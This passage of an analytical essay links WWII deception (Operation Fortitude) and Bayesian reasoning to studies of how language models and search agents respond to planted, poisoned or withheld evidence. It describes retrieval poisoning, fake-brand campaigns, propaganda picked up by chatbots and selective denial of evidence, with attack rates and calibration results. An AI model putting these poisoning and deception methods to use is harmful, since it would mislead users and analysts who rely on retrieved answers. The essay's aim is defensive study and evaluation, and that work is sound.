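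British codebreakers could then see how the Germans had reacted to each story. Tavares calls this a closed loop, in which the deceivers could drop or change whatever the Germans did not believe.

The deception greatly inflated German estimates of Allied strength. On May 31, 1944, six days before the landings, the German army's intelligence branch for the west counted 79 Allied divisions in Britain. The real number was about 38, according to Osprey Publishing's *Allied Deception Prior to D Day* (2019), an extract from an atlas by the historian Steven Zaloga. The branch had correctly located about 27 of these and counted more than 40 divisions that did not exist. The figures add up if the other 11 real divisions were also on its list but in the wrong places.

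The branch had no reliable way to check. Allied fighters kept most reconnaissance aircraft away, real divisions could use telephone lines instead of radio, and prisoners captured in Italy knew little about forces in Britain. Donovan says the Germans found the story hard to refute because agents, intercepted radio and aerial photographs all supported it. He calls these sources independent, and they may have looked that way to the Germans, but the Allies controlled or influenced all three.

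Whether one adversary controls all the sources matters a great deal for confidence in a claim. Suppose a claim starts at 50% probability, and honest sources are right 80% of the time, independently of one another. Suppose too that there is a 30% chance that one adversary controls all the sources and has them support the claim whether or not it is true.

| Number of reports, all supporting the claim | Confidence if the sources are honest and independent | Confidence with a 30% chance that one adversary controls them all |
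|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 66% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% |
| 3 | 98% | 68% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 56% |

A reader who ignores the adversary becomes almost certain after three agreeing reports, but should be only 68% confident. Beyond two reports, more agreement should lower confidence, because ten honest but imperfect sources would rarely all agree. Heuer found that people instead become more confident as more reports agree.

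Some in the German military doubted the Calais story. According to Osprey Publishing's extract, the navy's western command distrusted agents' reports of shipping massed in southeast England and correctly judged that most of the ships were around Portsmouth or just to the west. In late April and early May it warned of landings anywhere from the Somme to the Cotentin Peninsula, a stretch that includes Normandy. Luftwaffe officers noticed that Allied bombing of bridges over the Seine and the Loire seemed designed to cut Normandy off. Neither view had much influence in Berlin or at army headquarters in France. An analyst who considered the ships and the bridges together might have become less sure of Calais.

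Even so, German leaders never relied entirely on the landing coming at Calais. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, judge that Hitler and most of his generals were "quite sure" it would come there but continued to consider other sites and kept troops spread from Belgium to Cherbourg. On a scale from complete confusion to complete conviction, they place the Germans about three-quarters of the way to conviction just before the landings. This placement is a historian's judgment, and nobody can calculate a calibration gap from it because the German estimates did not include probabilities.

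The Allies landed in Normandy on June 6. Daniel and colleagues report that powerful German forces stayed near Calais for another six weeks, waiting for an invasion that never came. According to an extract from Osprey Publishing, Berlin remained convinced well into August that Normandy was only the first of several possible landings. The August date applies to that broader belief, not specifically to an expected attack at Calais.

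It is hard to say how much of this Fortitude caused, because the Germans had expected the invasion at Calais anyway. The Allies concluded that the half of the plan aimed at Norway had worked, because decrypted messages showed German troops staying there. But according to the U.S. Army manual, Hitler kept them there because he considered Norway his "zone of destiny", not because of the British plan.

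The case for Calais is stronger. Geography can explain why the Germans expected a landing there, but not why they believed in 40 divisions that didn't exist. That belief also made it reasonable to wait for a second invasion after the first, since without those divisions the Allies would have had far fewer troops left to launch one. Some caution is still needed because one of the main histories began as an internal British report (Publishers Weekly's *Fortitude* describes its origins) by Roger Hesketh, who had directed the double-agent side of the operation.

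### Which parts could apply to a language model

Some of Heuer's account of how people reason depends on things that a language model lacks, but the influence of expectations probably carries over. A model learns from its training text what usually happens, and if the documents it is given are ambiguous, it has to rely on that, as any reasoner would. The Allies had to break German codes to learn what Hitler expected, but an adversary can learn a model's expectations by querying a similar one.

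Whether small increments are a problem depends on how people use the model. If it receives all ten reports about Normandy in one prompt, it can in principle weigh them together, with no earlier conclusion to bias it. But a system might follow a crisis for weeks by writing a summary each evening and starting from it the next morning. If each summary says that the invasion is expected at Calais and omits that day's weak sign of Normandy, the ten reports never appear together, and the model is in much the same position as the analysts of 1973. A summary can also drop the words "a source who is usually right says" and state the claim as fact, which would reproduce the overconfidence that Heuer attributes to people who treat a fairly reliable report as certain.

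Heuer's advice to put the strongest evidence first depends partly on people forgetting. A document stays word for word in a model's prompt, but the model may still give it too little weight, and document order could matter for other reasons.

Another difference is that an analyst cannot forget a discredited report at will, but a model's operator can delete the report and start a new session. Doing so removes the report's influence only if the new session contains no summary or earlier answer that repeats its claim, and the model did not also learn the claim in training.

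A model might stick to an old estimate even though it has no career to protect. In a long conversation, it reads its earlier answers before giving the next one, and it may continue in the same direction. Testers could check this by giving two copies of a model the same reports in the same order, asking one for a probability after each report and the other only at the end. If the first copy's final probability for Calais is higher, its own earlier answers are the likely cause.

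Once an analyst has turned a chatbot's conclusion into a standard intelligence report, as happened with the Chinese ship, people at the agency have the usual reasons to defend it, including their careers, even if the model would give a different answer when asked again.

Language models are also very good at producing explanations, which may be their most worrying similarity to human analysts. Heuer thought that deceivers could survive leaks and mistakes because people are able to rationalize contrary evidence. A model can write a plausible reason for almost any discrepancy in seconds, and if the planted documents already contain one, as Fortitude's did for the Normandy landing, the model only has to repeat it.

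## What language models do with planted evidence

A planted document can mislead a language model only if the model reads it. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents that look relevant to the user's question and copies them into the model's prompt. Newer systems, called search agents, let the model run its own searches and choose which pages to open.

In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation in China invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it online. When people asked chatbots to recommend a smart bracelet, several listed the Apollo-9 among their top choices. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount the case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* and test ten agents on 154 other invented brands.

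If a search finds a forged ship's manifest, the software puts it in the prompt, and the model weighs it against the other documents and what it learned in training. The model then writes an answer, sometimes with a percentage for its confidence. Something at each step could lower that confidence.

### Finding the forgery

A search program scores documents by how well they match the question. A forged manifest may match better than the real one, because the forger wrote it with the question in mind. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts per question to a collection of millions, and models then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Each false text had to rank high in the search and produce the wrong answer once a model read it.

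*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that for many kinds of questions, including medical and financial ones, search agents often rely on surprisingly few pages, on sites where users post the content. This happens even though the agents appear to read widely and write their own queries, which an adversary cannot know in advance. An answer based on two such pages deserves less confidence than one based on twenty unrelated records, and an agent could count the sources behind its answer. It could also look for a source outside the adversary's control. With ordinary instructions, Bi and colleagues' agents found new evidence from such a source in only about 2% of the runs in which they had seen a fake brand.

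### Adding text to the prompt

Extra text can make a model more confident even when nobody has planted anything. *Look It Up* (2025) compared four models with and without ordinary web search. Search improved accuracy overall but worsened calibration in every model. Expected calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in small open models. Average stated confidence went up when they put two irrelevant passages next to the one that answered the question. Heuer described the same effect in people, though the cause in a model may be different.

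In a partial exception, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that confidence became more spread out when none of the retrieved passages helped. This offers some protection when a search finds nothing useful, but a forged manifest answers the question directly, so it looks helpful to the model.

### Weighing the document against memory

What a model learned in training could act as a check on planted evidence. In early tests, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, and models often still gave the answer they had learned. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model write coherent passages supporting wrong answers. Models then usually gave the passage's answer rather than the one they had learned. When the prompt contained passages on both sides, however, they tended to give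 the learned answer.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studied which real web pages persuade models on contested questions. A page's relevance to the question had the most influence. The models largely ignored features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

A model's memory is little help in judging claims about a ship's cargo, because the model has never seen the answer. Its main check is then the other documents in the prompt, and disagreement among them should often lower its confidence. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving models a correct passage, either alone or with two passages that supported wrong answers. With the correct passage alone, Llama-3.1-8B had an average expected calibration error of 0.09 across four sets of questions. Adding the false passages raised the error to about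 0.5. Confidence stayed about the same in the cases where they compared it directly.

A model can be right to keep the same confidence when its sources conflict. If honest sources are right 80% of the time and two of them contradict a third on a yes-or-no question, the majority answer is 80% likely, the same as after a single report. But one of the questions asked for the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*, and three passages named three different planets. A reader with no other information should give each planet a probability of about one third. The model chose a wrong planet and stated 80% confidence.

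### Stating a confidence

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets about four fictional worlds so that models could not answer from memory. They generated 15,476 articles and wrote 587 questions. In half the runs, they put one false article at the top of the first search results. The models could still search and read almost without limit, and their instructions included a warning that some sources were unreliable.

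With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and OpenAI's older o3 model's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents did little extra research. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools 6.6 times per question with the false article, compared with 6.5 times without it. Stated confidence stayed high, so calibration error and Brier scores got worse.

One question asked for the maximum fine under a fictional law. At least four articles gave the true figure, $2.5 million. The planted article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist, and called the true figure a common mistake. It explained away the contrary evidence in advance, as Fortitude's planners did with the Normandy landing. GPT-4o ran one search, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read truthful articles too and still gave the false figure.

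People who used the same search tool on 50 of the questions got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, so the agents had access to the evidence they needed. All the models in this test are old by late-2026 standards. Shah and Ozgur also tested only the top search position, but this may not matter much, because *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that search rank had limited influence on whether Google's Gemini Deep Research and two other research agents adopted a false conclusion.

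*DRNOISE* (2026) reports similar behavior in research agents. When one plausible page directly states a wrong answer, the agents do not consistently check the underlying records or act on what those records show.

Planted evidence can mislead a model even when it is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. A shipper could similarly plant a genuine manifest from an earlier voyage.

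The clearest measurements of confidence come from fast decision models, which return a choice and a probability without writing out any reasoning. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 1,440 calculation problems on web pages, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. Each problem had a clean version, one with a comment that asserted a false result, and one with a comment that misstated what the numbers meant. All three versions showed the true numbers. The table gives calibration gaps in percentage points, calculated from the reported confidence and accuracy.

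| Model | Clean page | False result | False meaning of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | −2 | +47 | +39 |
| Jev 1.14 | −1 | +6 | +53 |
| Luna Decisions | −2 | +46 | +10 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | −3 | +46 | +39 |

All four models were slightly underconfident on clean pages, and the developer of the two Jev models had trained them specifically for calibration. A false result lowered average accuracy by 42 points but confidence by only 4. Misstating what the numbers meant lowered accuracy by 54 points and confidence by 16. Planted comments therefore lowered confidence, but far too little. When a false result turned a right answer from Jev 1.13 into a wrong one, the model gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 80% in three cases out of four, so a user who acted only on answers above 80% would still have acted on most of those errors.

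False results misled the models more effectively on hard problems, which the models could not easily check in a single step. Misstating the numbers worked better on easy problems, where the models calculated correctly from the false numbers, so their skill at arithmetic did not protect them.

Many written answers contain no percentage, so readers judge confidence from the wording. Bi and colleagues had another model grade, from 0 to 2, how well each agent's wording matched the strength of its evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.93 on this measure but only 0.92 for recognizing unreliable evidence. It recommended a fake brand in 30% to 52% of the runs in which it saw one, depending on how elaborate the fake pages were. The grading model did not know which pages were fake, so a high score means that the wording matched how strong the evidence looked, which a deceiver can control.

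The fake pages had three levels of elaboration, from a bare assertion to a claim with apparent test results, certificates and user reports spread over several pages. The agents' average score for recognizing unreliable evidence fell from 1.02 at the simplest level to 0.33 at the most elaborate. Newer agents may respond more to signs of authority than the models Wan and colleagues tested, but they still do little to check whether those signs are genuine.

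### Commitment to questions nobody can answer

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested models on questions that evidence can hardly help answer, such as whether a stock will close higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline and tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment and treated declining as correct.

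Twelve models faced 40 of these cases. They committed 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators. In a separate test, seven models committed 0% of the time with no indicators, 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

Aggarwal then tested whether the figures had to be true, using 24 combinations of asset and date. In one version, the six technical indicators came from the same asset on an earlier date. In another, every figure on the panel was false, but Aggarwal adjusted them to agree with one another.

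| Models | Short real panel | Full real panel | False indicators, real prices | Every figure false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 24.5% | 37.6% | 38.3% | 36.8% |
| Three Claude models | 1.4% | 40.3% | 51.4% | 40.3% |

In the first column, which Aggarwal sometimes calls "no panel", the models saw prices and two indicators, so it is a different baseline from the 6.5% for the bare question. Nearly all of the 24.5% came from three models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, that committed on almost every question whatever they saw. Four others never committed, although one mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software could not read. Two more responded weakly.

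So the result depends largely on three models from one developer. Pooling all twelve also makes real and false panels look more alike, because several models gave the same response to everything. For the Claude models alone, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between a wholly false panel and a real one runs from −11 to +11 points, which doesn't rule out a sizable effect in either direction.

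A model's behavior on one set of questions also poorly predicted its behavior on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46% of the full real panels here but on none of the unpredictable questions in a related test on cryptocurrency, sports and weather. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% of the panels here and 86% of the questions in the related test. Across all twelve models, commitment rose between the bare question and the fullest panel in each of those three fields. The weather result is the weakest evidence because its panel included a real rain forecast that may have deserved some trust.

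Commitment rose by 48 points in the main experiment, but stated probabilities barely moved. Their average distance from 50% was 4.7 points for the bare question and 7.7 points with the full panel. If Aggarwal had counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, commitment with the full panel would have been 7.5%. A critic could fairly object that a model that answers 53% for a near coin flip has given the client an almost accurate probability.

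But the answers still scored worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.25. When the models favored a direction, their average confidence was about 58%, but they were right only 36% of the time, a calibration gap of about 22 points. Checking only the average forecast would not have revealed this, because the models gave prices a 49.1% chance of rising on average and prices rose in 50.6% of cases.

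The direction of these errors may be due to chance. The 257 answers cover only 40 cases, and the models agreed with each other 90% of the time, usually by following the recent trend. If prices reversed in that period, the models would all have done badly. The increase in commitment, however, does not depend on which way prices went.

The models could read the panels. When Aggarwal asked about something a panel showed, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, the twelve models answered 859 of 864 questions and got one wrong. When told to classify a question before acting, they also recognized unpredictable questions 90% of the time with the full panel, and they almost never committed after calling a question unpredictable. That instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

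Aggarwal also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The panels settled the question in some cases but not in others, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel. After training, it never committed to an answer on the original 40 cases but still answered answerable cases. This behavior also carried over to cryptocurrency, sports and weather, though more strongly in some training runs than in others.

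The trained versions did much worse when the response format asked only for a decision and a probability, with no room for reasoning. One run could no longer tell answerable questions from unpredictable ones at all. Across the eleven trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. The seven versions trained on the full set stated 84% confidence on average in this format but were right 57% of the time, a calibration gap of 27 points. One version trained on 516 cases did even worse, committing to an answer on all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions.

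The training examples used only two probabilities, 10% and 90%, which probably explains some of the excess confidence. The questions also differed between the formats, so the format may not explain the whole failure. Still, anyone designing a target list with a box for a confidence level should check whether that format allows the model to reason.

### What market questions can show about intelligence

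Technical indicators, real or false, are almost useless for predicting whether a price will rise, so the right response to every panel was the same. An honest manifest is good evidence, so a model should become more confident when it reads a manifest, while allowing for the chance of forgery. The market panels do not test whether models make that allowance. Nobody chose the false figures to push the models toward a particular answer, so the experiment also cannot show how far a deceiver could move a stated probability.

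Market questions are useful because testers know roughly how confident a model should be. If a model is more willing to answer a near coin flip when it sees a fuller panel, the panel's appearance is the most likely reason. Some intelligence questions are similar, such as whether a leader who has not yet decided will order an invasion next month. A page full of troop counts and radio intercepts might make a model more willing to forecast that decision, even if the figures are little help in predicting it. The market results make this a reasonable guess, but testers would need military material to confirm it.

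Aggarwal's test also has no penalty for declining to answer. But a commander facing a suspicious ship has to stop it or let it pass, and a model that declines to answer doesn't help her decide.

Public information may also be less useful for intelligence questions. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasting agents, found that web search helped on macroeconomic and sports questions but often made no difference or hurt on political ones. This may be because more of the important political information is private. If so, tests built on economic questions may make search look more useful than it would be to an intelligence analyst.

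### When models discount planted material

Models reject planted material in some conditions, most easily when something is visibly wrong. When Aggarwal showed the models a panel from a different asset, commitment fell to 3.5%, lower than with no panel at all, but a competent forger would avoid such a mismatch.

A little reasoning helps if the prompt also contains the truth. Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, which uses the same underlying model but can reason before it answers. On 48 of the problems, Luna Decisions got 29% of the pages with planted comments right. GPT-6 Luna got 83% right after only about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, which increased the time per answer from 0.2 seconds to about 1.8. But the true numbers were still on the page, and a model with only a forged manifest has nothing to check it against. These figures measure accuracy,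 and a model that gets more answers right may still be too sure of the rest.

Gains were smaller on Bi and colleagues' harder task. With explicit reasoning turned on, the share of runs in which Kimi-K3 recommended a fake brand it had seen fell from 48% to 38%, and the share for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 50% to 34%. A warning in the prompt lowered both shares further.

It may also help to check every document as a separate step before the main task begins. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, models asked to check the planted documents consistently classified them as misleading, yet research agents still adopted the false conclusions during longer investigations. Defenses applied before and after the research reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The models Aggarwal tested also judged correctly when told to make the judgment first.

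Training can also make a model less confident when documents conflict. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 2,000 examples, with a rule that a model given contradictory passages should answer as it would without them. On the *Simpsons* question, the trained model identified the conflict and gave its answer 10% confidence. The Llama model's average calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.27, but its accuracy also fell by about 5 points.

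The rule could cause trouble in intelligence work. A model learns nothing in training about a particular ship's cargo, so under this rule any contradiction would reduce its answer to little more than a guess. An adversary could exploit that by planting a report that contradicts a true one, even if nobody believed the planted report. This is a case of the ambiguity-increasing deception described earlier.

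*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) lowers a model's confidence according to how easily misleading remarks change its answer. On seven sets of ordinary classification questions, this cut average calibration error from 23% to 7%. The method works because the answers a model changes easily are more often wrong. A planted document could weaken that link. If a forged manifest is the only evidence about a ship, the model may keep giving the answer the manifest supports despite the misleading remarks, and its confidence will stay high.

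## Hidden evidence and what models conclude from silence

An adversary can mislead a model just by hiding evidence. If he moves his missile launchers only when no satellite is overhead, the analyst's files will contain no pictures of the launchers moving. A model judging whether he is preparing an attack must then decide what the lack of pictures means.

### When silence is evidence

Silence counts against an activity only if someone would probably have seen it. Let H be the claim that the adversary is preparing an attack, m the chance that collection misses real preparations, and s the chance that it reports nothing when there are none. With a prior of 50%, Bayes' rule gives

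P(H | silence) = m / (m + s)

Suppose the probability of preparations is 50% before any collection. Collection misses real preparations 20% of the time and reports nothing 95% of the time when there are none. Silence then lowers the probability to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. Suppose instead that the adversary knows the collection schedule and works around it, as India did before its 1998 nuclear tests, and the miss rate rises to 90%. Silence then lowers the probability only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

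The file looks the same in both cases. A model that assumes a 20% miss rate when the true rate is 90% will be about 30 points too confident that nothing is happening. Denial also weakens the reports that do get through. At a 20% miss rate, a report of preparations supports 94% confidence, but at 90% it supports only 67%, because false reports make up a larger share of all reports.

Additional satellite passes help less than they seem to. The table assumes that each pass has the miss rates above and that passes miss the preparations purely by chance.

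| Passes that saw nothing | Probability of preparations if the adversary does not know the schedule | Probability with a 30% chance that he knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 30% |
| 2 | 4% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 19% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 15% |

After ten passes that find nothing, a reader who ignores the possible leak will think an attack is practically impossible, when the probability is about one in seven. All ten passes may have failed for the same reason, just as ten reports that agree may all come from one adversary.

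Silence can raise the probability of preparations only if it is more likely when preparations are under way than when they are not, which here means a miss rate above 95%. Analysts who took the lack of evidence in Iraq in 2002 as a sign of concealment had to make the same kind of assumption.

### What ordinary text teaches about gaps

If a city newspaper's archive has no report of an earthquake on some date, there was almost certainly no earthquake, because reporters would have covered it. If an encyclopedia doesn't give a minor official's birthplace, probably nobody bothered to write it down. A model can learn from such examples when missing information is evidence that something didn't happen. But hardly any of these gaps exist because someone was hiding information from this particular reader. Open data can therefore teach a model something like the 20% miss rate, but not how much that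 rate rises when an adversary knows who is looking and when.

Ordinary text also leaves out evidence. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models neglect people who faced a question and left no answer. Someone who can't solve a programming problem usually posts nothing, so the written record contains many answers and few admissions of ignorance.

Developers sometimes use a blanket rule to keep models from misreading silence. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes the rule that silence never refutes a claim, because without it a naive checker treats "not mentioned" as "refuted". This is sensible for an encyclopedia. But if the probability of preparations starts at 50% and collection would catch them 80% of the time, finding nothing should lower the probability to 17%, and the rule would leave it at 50%.

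### Judging whether a record is complete

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell a complete record from a partial one. In one question, the model is asked whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and is shown a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the right answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or an index of the main track only, the right answer is "unknown". The main test has 2,500 pairs of cases that differ only in how much the record covers.

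Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" on 37% of incomplete records, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41% and Gemma-4-12B on 76%. The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a record was incomplete. Across the four main prompts, they got at most 28% of these cases right, compared with 82% to 100% of the matching complete records. Telling them to answer "unknown" when in doubt partly replaced one error with another. Qwen's wrong "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but its needless "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%.

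These are small models, and larger ones may do better. But even a perfect score would not show that a model can handle an adversary who hides evidence, because the records in this test describe their own coverage accurately. A satellite log may accurately list a picture of every site every day, but if the adversary keeps everything indoors when the pictures are taken, a model that reads the log correctly would still answer no.

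Models can miss a gap even when they have the complete text to compare. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on a score that penalizes both missed lines and false claims. Three of the models had little trouble finding lines inserted into poems. The researchers suspect that a model's attention mechanism, which links each part of a prompt to other parts, has nothing to link to where a line is gone. Marking each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average.

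The models in that test are from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are probably out of date. The marking idea could still be useful. An agency could list in the model's prompt the hours when no sensor was watching a site, which are the hours an adversary who knows the schedule will use.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) proposes scoring how an agent searched as well as what it answered. Before reporting that something did not happen, an agent must have looked where a record of it would be. By default, the search counts for 70% of the score. This catches an agent that gave up too early, but it doesn't detect an adversary who made sure those places were empty.

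### Answering on too little evidence

More often, an analyst has several documents about a site but lacks the one that would settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly by Google researchers, examined this situation on three sets of questions. The researchers call the documents in a prompt sufficient if the documents support some plausible answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted the cases as sufficient or insufficient, after agreeing with human labels on 93% of 115 examples. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of the question of which laboratory's room 404 gave the "page not found" error its name. A passage explaining what the error means is on topic but insufficient.

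Models generally declined fewer questions when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, though GPT-4o's barely changed. Part of that drop is appropriate, because many of the documents contained the answer. More worryingly, Google's smaller Gemma model answered 10% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66% wrongly when the documents were insufficient.

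A model that refused to answer whenever something was missing would also withhold many correct answers. The larger models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient documents, mostly from what they had learned in training, which would not cover a secret troop movement.

Joren and colleagues deliberately define sufficiency so that documents can be sufficient even when they support a wrong answer, because nobody knows the right answer when the system is in use. A program that checks for sufficiency before answering would therefore accept a forged manifest, or a genuine file from which an adversary has withheld the one document that contradicts the rest.

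*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the math and science questions were solvable problems with everything before the final question deleted. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing facts, and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. A prompt describing when not to answer helped both kinds of model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

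All of those models are old, but newer ones still have this weakness. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six newer vision models by giving them a picture and instructions for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object was not in the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could have meant more than one object. They did better when the problem was obvious, and a competent adversary will try to keep it from being obvious.

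### Confidence that follows the evidence

Declining is all or nothing, and a commander may prefer a number that falls when important evidence is missing. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call this evidence-state calibration. An evidence state is a question together with the evidence available at that moment. Let c be the model's confidence, before it answers, that it will answer correctly, and p the chance that it will. Confidence must match p on average. For any two evidence states s and t of the same question, it must also change by the same amount:

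c(t) − c(s) ≈ p(t) − p(s)

The second condition rules out a model that always states its average accuracy, like the forecaster who says 80% every time. Such a model's stated confidence doesn't drop when a page is missing.

The training method SuffiCE starts by making several versions of each problem with different evidence. The problems are medical cases with sections of the record left out, and questions that need information from three paragraphs to answer. The model answers each version ten times. The researchers then ask it whether to answer or seek more information, and train the probability it gives to "answer" to match the share of its ten answers that were right.

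SuffiCE lowered Brier scores by 20% to 60% across four models and three datasets. On questions where each paragraph was needed to understand the next, the untrained model was 71% confident when given the first two of three paragraphs, but it succeeded only 6% of the time. Training lowered its confidence to 16%. Training only on complete files gave worse results on every measure, which suggests that a model needs practice with incomplete files to judge them well. However, the untrained Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three datasets.

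The skill transferred only partly. A model trained on emergency admissions had a Brier score of 0.19 on cases from medical licensing exams, compared with 0.27 without training and 0.11 after training on exam cases. Training on exam cases gave a worse score on emergency admissions than no training at all, 0.17 against 0.12, although the model became better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Military files differ from hospital records much more than exam cases do.

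SuffiCE also treats seeking more information as the alternative to answering. Aggarwal distinguishes questions missing a fact that more information could supply from questions that nobody can answer in advance. A question about a hidden deployment fits neither category well, because the fact exists but another search may return only what the adversary allows.

### When an opponent chooses what to leave out

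In Sufficient Context, some gaps were in the original datasets and others arose because a search program missed something. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted text mechanically, and SuffiCE removed evidence in combinations fixed in advance. None of the three studies withheld evidence to make a particular wrong answer look right, as an adversary would.

Suppose an army will attack in either the north or the south, with even odds, and each observation points to the right sector 60% of the time when nobody hides or fakes evidence. The army plans to attack in the north. It hides everything that points there and leaves four observations that point south. All four are accurate, such as sightings of real trucks on a southern road. A reader who treats them as an ordinary sample will be 84% confident of an attack in the south.

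If there is a 30% chance that the army selects what the reader sees in this way, the same four observations make an attack in the north 78% likely. This is because four unselected observations would all point to the right sector only 13% of the time, whereas an army that hides all other evidence makes them agree every time. The calculation is fragile because the army could leave one northern clue visible to make the evidence look more natural.

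This is partial denial, and it can be more dangerous than hiding everything. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), web search helps chatbots decline questions about things that do not exist, probably because the search finds no matches. An empty file may prompt the same caution. The Royal Air Force practiced partial denial in 1944 when it let the occasional German aircraft photograph the Firth of Forth.

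One-sided evidence seems to make models less cautious. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) grouped unanswerable questions by the evidence that a search happened to return. Six models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when all of the evidence was negative, but only 16% to 20% when all of it was positive. The questions in the two groups may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that removing the negative evidence would have the same effect. An adversary may not need to remove all of it. In *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot test on two stories whose characters are not fully cooperative, models tended to pick out striking grounds for suspicion and overlook less obvious evidence against it.

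A test of selective hiding could give a model three versions of the same case, one with all the evidence, one with some items removed at random, and one with the same number removed by someone who knows the answer and wants the model to get it wrong. If accuracy is lower in the third version than in the second but confidence is not, the extra calibration gap is due to the choice of what to hide. Testers would also need cases in which evidence is absent because nothing happened, not because someone hid it. Otherwise, a model could pass by being suspicious whenever evidence is absent.

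They could also keep the file the same and change only the background information about collection. With the earlier figures, a model should put the probability of preparations at about 17% if the adversary does not know the satellite schedule, and about 49% if he does.

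## Repeated falsehoods on the web and in training data

When honest evidence is scarce, an adversary can make a false claim look well supported by publishing it in many places. Chinese state media and pro-China websites have spread a false story that eight million people in Taiwan signed an online petition to impeach the island's president. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested eleven chatbots on this story and nine other false claims. Mistral's chatbot rejected the petition story in English but confirmed it in Mandarin, crediting "multiple media reports" and citing Xinhua, China's state news agency. DeepSeek cited the Chinese-language site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site that looked like an ordinary news outlet but that a French government agency had linked to Chinese state media employees.

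An analyst who saw all three citations might think that three sources had confirmed the story. Intelligence services call this circular reporting, in which one claim reaches the analyst through several channels and so seems to be confirmed. A chatbot can sometimes spot it. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), ChatGPT was asked about the same petition and noted that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts".

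Circular reporting can happen even when no one intends to deceive. If the mistaken report about the Chinese ship had stayed in a military database, another chatbot could have retrieved it later and treated it as a second source for the first chatbot's error.

### Three reports with one origin

Suppose a claim starts at 50% probability and three reports support it, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. If the sources are honest and independent, Bayes' rule gives 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the right confidence is 80%, the same as after one report.

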